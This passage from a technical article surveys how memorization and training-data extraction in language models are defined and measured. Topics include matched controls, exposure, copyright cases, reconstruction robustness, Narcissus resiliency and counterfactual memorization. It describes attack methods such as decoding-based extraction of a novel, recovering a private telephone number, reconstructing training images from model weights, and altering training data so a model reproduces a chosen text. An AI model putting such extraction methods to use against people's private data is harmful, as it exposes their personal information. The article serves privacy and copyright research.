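A form of beam search that takes about as much computation as 20 random samples recovered 10.4 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* verbatim, including 1.8 per cent of the book that random sampling would not be expected to produce in 100,000 attempts. A text that cannot be extracted today could therefore become extractable from the same model if someone finds a better decoding method.

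### Can a model complete text that it never saw?

Other researchers doubt that reproducing a text is good evidence of memorization. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and found about 152,000 passages of 50 tokens whose second half it could produce when given the first. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete about 40 per cent of them.

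A much stricter filter deleted any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with the passages. This removed about 31 per cent of the training data, yet the retrained model still completed about 1 per cent of the passages.

*How much do language models memorize?* objects more generally that people can coerce a model into producing almost any string, and that limiting the prompt doesn't show whether the output came from memorization or generalization, as in the earlier example of 2¹⁰⁰.

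Cooper and colleagues reply that near copies of training texts also count as members of the training set, and that neither group removed these copies from the texts it treated as unseen. They argue that if a model completes a passage after training on a slightly different version, this is memorization, not a counterexample. They add that the failure of one extraction procedure is not evidence against claims based on another procedure with its own controls.

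Liu and colleagues' findings largely support this reply. One of the surviving passages came from a website that repeats the same questions about the origin and crest of each family name. Another was a standard definition of dyslexia. Liu and colleagues searched the original training data for versions of a few randomly chosen surviving passages and found near copies of every one. As they made the filter stricter, the remaining passages increasingly followed simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the exact-deletion experiment on a smaller scale, also found that many of the texts its model could complete were licences and other boilerplate.

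Liu and colleagues distinguish "completion" from "extraction", which they say also requires proof that the text was in the training data. The dispute over this experiment is therefore mostly about how close a copy must be for the text to count as part of that data. Matched controls also answer the objection about arithmetic. If a model can add, it will answer new sums just as well, so the sum from its training data won't score above them.

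In a second experiment, which is harder to answer, Liu and colleagues took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including a Google blog post about a quantum computing chip, and made up to 2,000 altered copies of each. In one version, they replaced half the tokens with random ones. After brief training on such copies, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could reproduce one of the texts verbatim.

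None of these copies would be within a few edits of the original, so the text would be a non-member under any strict definition of a near copy. Yet it would almost certainly score far above matched controls. A tester could correctly conclude from the score that the model held information about the text, but would be wrong to conclude that the training data contained the text or a near copy. This problem matters mainly if someone manipulates the data on purpose, since Liu and colleagues failed to produce the effect with natural text.

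### What the controls can't settle

Sometimes no well-matched controls exist. A tester checking a Sherlock Holmes story, for example, can't get new ones by Arthur Conan Doyle, and would have to use new mysteries by other authors or new English prose in general. Cooper and colleagues accept such comparisons if researchers describe the controls and qualify their claims.

Poorly matched controls can produce false positives. If the controls for a page about the Ragsdale family name are ordinary web pages, the page may appear memorized because its standard questions are predictable. The difference in scores should disappear if the controls are new pages about other names on the same site.

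The controls must also be selected in the same way as the target. An author might search a whole novel for the sentence the model reproduces best. Comparing that sentence with randomly chosen controls would be unfair, because the best of several thousand sentences will score highly even in a book the model has never seen. The author would have to search each control book in the same way and compare the best sentence from each book.

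The false-positive rate applies to each text separately. If someone tests 5,000 non-members at a rate of 0.1 per cent, about five will appear memorized. Keeping the chance of even one false claim at 0.1 per cent would take about five million controls with the simplest statistical correction.

The rate also describes texts drawn in the same way as the controls, so it may not hold for a particular text. In the hypothetical example from Zhang and colleagues, half of all models trained without a certain text still predict it perfectly, and the test would wrongly support a claim that any one of those models had memorized it. The test limits how often this error occurs across many texts, but a tester with only one model can't rule it out for any particular text.

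A text that fails the test may still have been in the training data, and the model may even have memorized it. About 97 per cent of the 50-token Wikipedia passages failed at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, although OLMo 2 was trained on all of them.

### Exposure, an earlier ranking method

For a secret chosen at random, well-matched controls are easy to find, because they are the other secrets that might have been chosen. *The Secret Sharer*, a 2018 paper by Carlini, Liu and colleagues, used this idea to test whether a model had memorized a single sentence. The researchers planted an invented secret in the training data, such as "The random number is" followed by random digits. After training, they ranked the planted secret among all the possible ones by the probability that the model gave to each. They defined its exposure as

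exposure(x) = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank(x),

where |R| is the number of possible secrets. A ten-digit number that ranks first out of 10¹⁰ has an exposure of about 33 bits, while one that ranks in the middle has an exposure of 1 bit.

Exposure is closely related to the p-value of the conformal test. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of rank(x)/|R|, the share of possible secrets that score at least as high as x. If the model had never seen the secret, the chance of an exposure of 10 bits or more would be at most 1 in 1,024. The p-value of 0.005 in the earlier example corresponds to 7.6 bits.

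With planted secrets, exchangeability holds by design because the researchers chose the secret at random from a known set of alternatives. For an existing text such as *The Da Vinci Code*, nobody can list the novels Dan Brown might have written instead, so the tester has to look for controls.

### Use in copyright disputes

Lemley and Cooper report more than a hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright. Most concern training on copyrighted works, and a growing number concern outputs. A newer question is whether the model itself is a copy of the works it has memorized. If it is, anyone who downloads the weights makes another copy, even if the model never outputs the text.

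Courts have disagreed about this. In November 2025, a Munich court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of certain song lyrics. That same year, an English court decided that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. American courts have not yet ruled on the question.

Lemley and Cooper expect courts to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if it is "straightforward" to extract the work in outputs. They consider this the most likely result under current American law, though an unsatisfying one as policy. (Lemley discloses having represented defendants in several of these cases, but had no clients as of July 2026.)

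The choice of legal test could matter a lot for a book like *The Da Vinci Code*. Under a functional approach, the 12.3 per cent that can be extracted within the query budget would be more relevant than the 68.5 per cent that the model has memorized, although no court has said how many queries still count as straightforward. The US Copyright Office more broadly treats anything contained in the weights as a fixed copy, which would make the 68.5 per cent more important.

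Matched controls also affect which research can serve as evidence. Cooper criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper that prospective plaintiffs wanted to cite, for reporting that models could reproduce up to 85–90 per cent of a book. Its researchers gave fine-tuned models a detailed summary of each passage and had them generate 100 versions of the passage. After removing five-word phrases already in the prompt, they counted every run of five or more words that matched any part of the book.

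Cooper's main objections are that five words are far too few (the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words) and that the summaries could supply much of the wording. In 24 of the 243 results, reported coverage was 20 to 51 per cent even though no output matched its own passage for more than 20 consecutive words.

The paper included a control in which the researchers fine-tuned the models on synthetic stories instead of real books. GPT-4o still "covered" 19.4 per cent of *The Handmaid's Tale*. But this control changed the fine-tuning data, and the model had probably still seen the book under test. A matched comparison would have applied the whole procedure to books published after training.

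Cooper accepts the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine extraction. Because the comparison is missing, nobody can tell how much of the reported coverage reflects memorization, though the coverage figures could still be correct.

### Matched controls for the five test strings

A sentence pasted into the prompt doesn't count as extracted, because the model repeats sentences it never saw in training equally well. The first line of *Harry Potter* might still count as extracted under a different procedure, such as prompting the model with the book's title and comparing the result with the first lines of new novels.

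For "34" written 1,000 times, suitable controls are other pairs of digits repeated just as often. The model should continue these about as readily, so the string again doesn't count as extracted, even if it was in the training data. The controls must be the same kind of text as the string, because it would easily score above 2,000-character passages of ordinary prose.

The contact record is the easiest of the five to test well. The tester can keep the name and area code and replace the other seven digits of the telephone number with random ones. In the earlier example, the model gave the correct number a probability of 0.01 and a wrong one 0.02. A sample of 999 random numbers is very unlikely to include that wrong number, so the p-value would almost certainly be 0.001, the lowest possible. If the wrong number has the same area code, the correct one ranks second out of ten million, an exposure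 of about 22 bits. With 299 queries, the tester would have a 95 per cent chance of extracting the correct number, so it is extractably memorized under any larger budget.

Testing Wayne Gretzky's line this way takes more controls than the retest of the compression ratio provided. With Jalen Brunson's remark as the only control, the p-value can't be lower than 1/2. A claim at the 1 per cent level needs at least 99 recent remarks by other athletes, similar in length and style. The tester must run the same prompt search on each remark, and can't claim extraction if the search works about as well for them as for Gretzky's line. A prompt that gives only the speaker's name would probably separate Gretzky's line from the rest, since a model could hardly produce a new remark from the name alone.

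Any claim that Llama 2 had memorized Brunson's remark would be a false positive. At the 1 per cent level, false positives should occur on average for no more than one in a hundred such remarks.

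## Definitions that judge the training procedure instead of one model

Matched controls keep the model fixed and vary the text, as Cooper and colleagues did with new Wikipedia entries. Other definitions vary the dataset. Let S be a random draw from a distribution D over datasets, and let y = M(S) be the model that a training procedure M produces from S. An attacker A sees y and outputs z, and R(S, z) = 1 means that z recovers something from S. Let T be a second, independent draw from D that M never uses.

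The attacker has to choose A before S is drawn, so a program that always outputs the same text succeeds on S exactly as often as on T. A definition that compares the two success rates therefore doesn't count that program's successes as extraction.

### Comparing the attacker with the best fixed guess

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, consider an attacker who knows the training algorithm and every training record except one. They call this attacker unrealistic, but a procedure that withstands it also withstands weaker attackers. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) describes attackers who know only some of the other records.

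The distribution π represents what the attacker believes about Z in advance, and ℓ measures the error of a reconstruction. M is (η, γ)-reconstruction-robust if, for every set K of known records and every attack A,

Pr[ℓ(Z, A(M(K ∪ {Z}))) ≤ η] ≤ γ.

To judge whether γ is small, we need to know how well someone could do without the model. The best fixed guess succeeds with probability

κ = max over z₀ of Pr[ℓ(Z, z₀) ≤ η].

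Balle and colleagues connect this to differential privacy, a property of procedures in which changing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most exp(ε). They prove that such a procedure is reconstruction-robust with γ = κ × exp(ε). For a random ten-digit telephone number, κ is one in ten billion. Even with ε = 10, which is weak privacy by the usual standards, an attacker recovers the number with probability at most 22,026/10¹⁰, or about one in 450,000. If the attacker already knows eight of the digits, κ rises to 1/100 and the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no guarantee.

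They also carried out the attack on small image classifiers. The attacker trained many practice models, each on the known images plus one substitute, and then trained another network to reconstruct the substitute from a model's weights. This network produced close copies of the missing images. On handwritten digits, it failed when the attacker didn't know the released model's random starting weights, even with five million practice models. The attack therefore relied on repeating the training procedure quite precisely.

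Cohen and colleagues restate the definition for whole datasets. M is robust if every attacker A satisfies

Pr[R(S, A(y)) = 1] ≤ exp(ε) × max over z* of Pr[R(T, z*) = 1] + δ.

The maximum is the success rate of the best fixed output z*, and ε and δ set how far the attacker may exceed it.

Their counterexample is a distribution in which each image is the *Mona Lisa* with probability 1/2 and otherwise a photograph of a random citizen. A dataset of 20 such images contains the *Mona Lisa* with probability 1 − 2⁻²⁰, so an attacker who always outputs the *Mona Lisa* fails for only about one dataset in a million. The baseline is almost 1, and no attacker can do noticeably better. A procedure that published all 20 images would therefore satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 2⁻²⁰, even though it would expose every citizen in the dataset.

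The original version handles this example better because only one record is unknown and the baseline is 1/2. An attack that recovered every citizen's photograph but never the *Mona Lisa* would do no better than 1/2. But the definition covers all attacks, including one that outputs the *Mona Lisa* whenever the model reveals no citizen. That attack always succeeds, so the procedure fails for any γ below 1.

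### Counting only outputs that a fresh dataset would seldom match

One way to exclude the *Mona Lisa* is to give credit only for outputs that are unlikely to fit a fresh dataset. Cohen and colleagues' next definition requires that every attacker's output z = A(y) satisfies

Pr[R(S, z) = 1 and Pr over T of R(T, z) = 1 is at most τ] ≤ ε.

The *Mona Lisa* fits almost every fresh dataset, so it earns nothing. A citizen's photograph fits very few, so it counts.

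The difficulty is choosing τ and ε. Suppose half of all datasets contain the *Mona Lisa* and the rest contain only photographs of citizens. τ must be below 1/2 to exclude the painting, and ε should be close to 0 because recovering a photograph ought to be rare.

Thresholds that work for photographs give absurd results when the dataset consists of random bits and the attacker has to name one position and its value. Any answer fits a fresh dataset with probability exactly 1/2. If τ is below 1/2, no answer counts, so even a procedure that publishes the whole dataset is "safe". If τ is 1/2 or more, every answer counts. An attacker who always says that the first bit is 1 then succeeds half of the time, so if ε is below 1/2, even a procedure that publishes nothing is "unsafe".

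### Narcissus resiliency

Cohen and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by comparing each attacker with itself. They name the property Narcissus resiliency, after the figure in Greek myth who became obsessed with his own reflection. M is Narcissus-resilient for a family of distributions if, for every D in the family and every attacker A,

Pr[R(S, A(y)) = 1] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[R(T, A(y)) = 1] + δ.

Both sides use the same model y = M(S) and the same output A(y), and differ only in the dataset given to R. To show that M is unsafe, an attacker needs an output that fits S but usually doesn't fit T.

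A program that always prints the *Mona Lisa* is equally likely to succeed on both sides of the inequality, so it can never violate it. But if there are a million citizens, a fresh dataset of 20 images has only about a one in 100,000 chance of containing a given citizen's photograph, so an attacker who reliably recovers such photographs from y violates the inequality by a wide margin.

The baseline also adjusts to the difficulty of the task. Suppose that S consists of n random bits and the attacker must name k positions and give all their values correctly. Whatever the attacker does, the answer fits the independent dataset T with probability exactly 2⁻ᵏ, so resiliency requires

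Pr[all k values are correct] ≤ exp(ε) × 2⁻ᵏ + δ.

For one bit the baseline is 1/2, and for 20 bits it is about one in a million.

The choice of R still matters. Suppose that M reveals exactly ten of the bits. If k = 10, an attacker can name those ten and succeed every time, against a baseline of one in 1,024. If k = 20, the attacker must guess ten more and succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. That is still about 1,000 times the baseline for that task, but a definition with δ = 0.001 would permit it. The leak is the same in both cases, so a task that is too hard can hide it.

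Cohen and colleagues show that the same framework can express several established kinds of security, including differential privacy and the security of encryption. It can also allow procedures that differential privacy rules out. One of their examples publishes the exact proportion of people who answered yes to a question, unless the proportion is very close to 0 or 1. The exception is necessary because such a proportion can help an attacker identify who said yes. For example, if each of 1,000 people says yes with probability one in a million, an attacker who sees a published proportion of 0.001 knows that exactly one person did. Naming someone at random is then right with probability 1/1,000, compared with one in a million for a fresh dataset.

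### From a safe procedure to extraction from its models

Lemma 3.2 in Cohen and colleagues' paper connects this protection to extraction from a particular model. An attacker B sees y and writes a program A. The program is extraction evidence for a dataset if A(y) recovers something from it and A is much shorter than any program that could do so without the model, as the Kolmogorov definition requires. If M is Narcissus-resilient for the relation that checks both conditions, then

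Pr[A is extraction evidence for S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[A is extraction evidence for T] + δ.

The lemma follows from applying the resiliency inequality with the pair (y, A) as the attacker's output. Since M never used T, a program the attacker writes after seeing y should rarely extract anything from T, except texts that most datasets share. The lemma then implies that such programs rarely extract anything distinctive from S either.

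The lemma requires resiliency for this combined relation, and resiliency for R alone may not be enough. The two conditions coincide when B always outputs programs below some fixed length and nearly every dataset is complex enough for those programs to count as short.

A more serious limitation is that B may see only y, so the lemma doesn't cover attackers who consult the training data, as those who attacked Imagen did.

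A training procedure can be safe against outsiders even when the Kolmogorov definition counts a text as extractable from the model it produces. Suppose that each dataset contains a random text x of 10,000 bits and a random key of 100 bits. M repeats the key 100 times, flips each bit of x where the repeated key has a 1, and returns the result as the model y. To someone who sees only y, all 2¹⁰⁰ keys are equally likely, so no attacker can recover x exactly with probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The procedure is therefore resilient with a negligible δ. But someone who looks up the key in the training data can write a program of fewer than 1,000 bits that recovers all of x from y. Under the Kolmogorov definition, x is then extractable from y with a quality of at least 0.9.

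### Two safe releases can be unsafe together

Developers often train several models on the same data, and Narcissus resiliency for each release doesn't guarantee it for all of them together. Cohen and colleagues show this with XOR (⊕), which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree.

Let the dataset consist of two independent random strings, x and u, and let the attacker's goal be to recover x. One procedure publishes u, which has nothing to do with x. Another publishes x ⊕ u, which on its own is also a uniformly random string, whatever x is. For example:

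| | Bits |
|---|---|
| The secret x | 1011 |
| Published by one procedure: u | 0110 |
| Published by the other: x ⊕ u | 1101 |
| XOR of the two published strings | 1011 |

Each procedure alone is perfectly resilient, with ε = δ = 0. An attacker who has both outputs guesses x correctly every time, but the same guess matches a fresh m-bit x with probability 2⁻ᵐ.

Resiliency for one distribution does not guarantee protection against an attacker who has since learned more about the data. Once u is public, it no longer hides x in the other release. Differential privacy still holds after repeated releases, although the guarantee weakens with each one. Cohen and colleagues also prove a limited result for Narcissus resiliency with ε = 0, using a version of the definition that covers every pair of datasets differing in one record.

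### What the attacker already knew

Narcissus resiliency has to hold for each distribution D separately, against attackers who may have tailored their method to that D, so the attacker in effect knows D. Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction*, argue that this can credit an attack with information the attacker already had.

Suppose that each record has 200 random bits, split into 100 consecutive pairs, and that M publishes only whether the two bits in each pair are equal. The 100 published bits leave 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities for the record, and no attacker can guess noticeably more than half of its bits. But if D draws its records from a fixed list of a million, an attacker who has the list can recover the record exactly by finding the entry that matches the published bits, because a wrong entry would match with negligible probability.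 Picking one entry from a million takes only about 20 bits of information, and the list supplies the other 180.

Kaplan and colleagues therefore make the distribution D random too, drawing it from a known prior and then drawing both S and T from D. The inequality is the same as for Narcissus resiliency, but a single attacker must succeed on average over the possible distributions. In the example, the attacker would know how someone generated the list but not what is on it.

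They also allow the attacker some side information, K, about the particular dataset or distribution. In one version, recovering a record z counts only if K left enough of it unknown. The measure is surprisal, h(z) = −log₂ Pr(z), and the condition is

h(z | K, the other records) ≥ ξ × h(z | the other records).

A random ten-digit telephone number has a surprisal of about 33 bits. If the attacker already knows eight digits, about 6.6 bits remain, a fifth of the total. With ξ = 1/2, completing the number wouldn't count as a successful reconstruction. It would still harm the number's owner, and Kaplan and colleagues stress that they are not defining privacy.

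The new definition separates reconstruction from membership inference, which means finding out whether a known record was in the data. Kaplan and colleagues study a procedure that publishes the exact average of each column in a table of yes/no answers. They use a prior known in privacy research for making membership inference hard to prevent. Under this prior, an attacker without side information almost never gets within 4 per cent of any row, but an attacker who knows every row but one can find the last by subtraction. Adding a modest amount of noise to each average prevents reconstruction under the surprisal version of the definition, even for tables with very many columns. Preventing membership inference would require the number of rows to grow substantially with the number of columns.

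### Training with and without a text

Another kind of definition focuses on one training example and varies whether the dataset contains it. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, applied this idea to image classifiers. For a training procedure M, a dataset S and an image i with label c, they define memorization as

mem(i) = Pr[M(S) gives i the label c] − Pr[M(S without i) gives i the label c].

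If models label the image correctly 95 per cent of the time after training on it and 15 per cent of the time otherwise, the score is 0.8. Because training is random, estimating these probabilities takes many training runs. For a dataset of 50,000 images, Feldman and Zhang calculate that estimating every score to within a standard deviation of 0.1 would take millions of runs.

They reduced the computation needed by training each model on a random 70 per cent of the data. Each image is then in the training data of some models but not others, so the same models can be used to estimate the scores of all the images. They still had to train 2,000 models for the image collection ImageNet. About 32 per cent of its training images had an estimated score of at least 0.3.

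*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* extends the formula to text by replacing correct labels with the share of tokens a model predicts correctly. For each of three datasets, the researchers trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents. A typical document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from about 300.

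An old press notice in capital letters scored 0.65 and a news report about a suspended student scored 0.28. A stock-market notice with many near copies scored 0.04, because removing one copy of a text changes little when the others remain. The score for a single page that quotes Wayne Gretzky would be close to zero even if every model could reproduce the line. Very difficult texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them had not learned them.

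*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) interprets a large difference as a sign that good performance comes from training on the text. That is sound on average, but not necessarily for any one model. In the earlier example, half of all models predict a text perfectly without having seen it. If every model trained on the text predicts it perfectly, the score is 0.5, but any one of those trained models might have predicted it perfectly without that training.

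### One string and one finished model

Of the five test strings, only the private contact record could clearly count as a success for the attacker under Narcissus resiliency. A sentence the attacker made up fits S no more often than T, and the same is true of Jalen Brunson's remark if D produces only data from before 2026. Almost any large collection of web text contains Gretzky's line, and "34" written 1,000 times is about as likely to appear in T as in S.

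Even for the contact record, the result depends on D. If T is another crawl of the same web, it probably includes the page with the record, so the baseline is high and recovering the record may not count. If people's addresses and telephone numbers also vary randomly under D, T almost certainly contains different ones, so recovering the record counts. A developer who trained on one crawl has only that dataset, which doesn't determine which other datasets D should allow.

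Fixing the dataset doesn't solve this. If D always returns the actual training data, then T = S, and all three of the definitions that Cohen and colleagues compare become useless:

- The best fixed guess succeeds with probability 1, so no attacker can beat it.
- Every successful output fits T with certainty, so none counts for any τ below 1.
- The two sides of the Narcissus comparison are equal, so no attacker can violate it.

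A procedure that published its entire dataset would pass all three tests.

Cohen and colleagues also use a version in which a coin toss selects one of two training datasets. An auditor could let these differ only in the contact record, but the probabilities in the definition would still cover both results of the toss and every model that M might return. A procedure that publishes everything once in a million runs satisfies the inequality with δ = 10⁻⁶, even if the model the auditor is examining came from that one run.

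Counterfactual memorization does give a score to a named text, but nobody can compute it from one finished model without further training runs.
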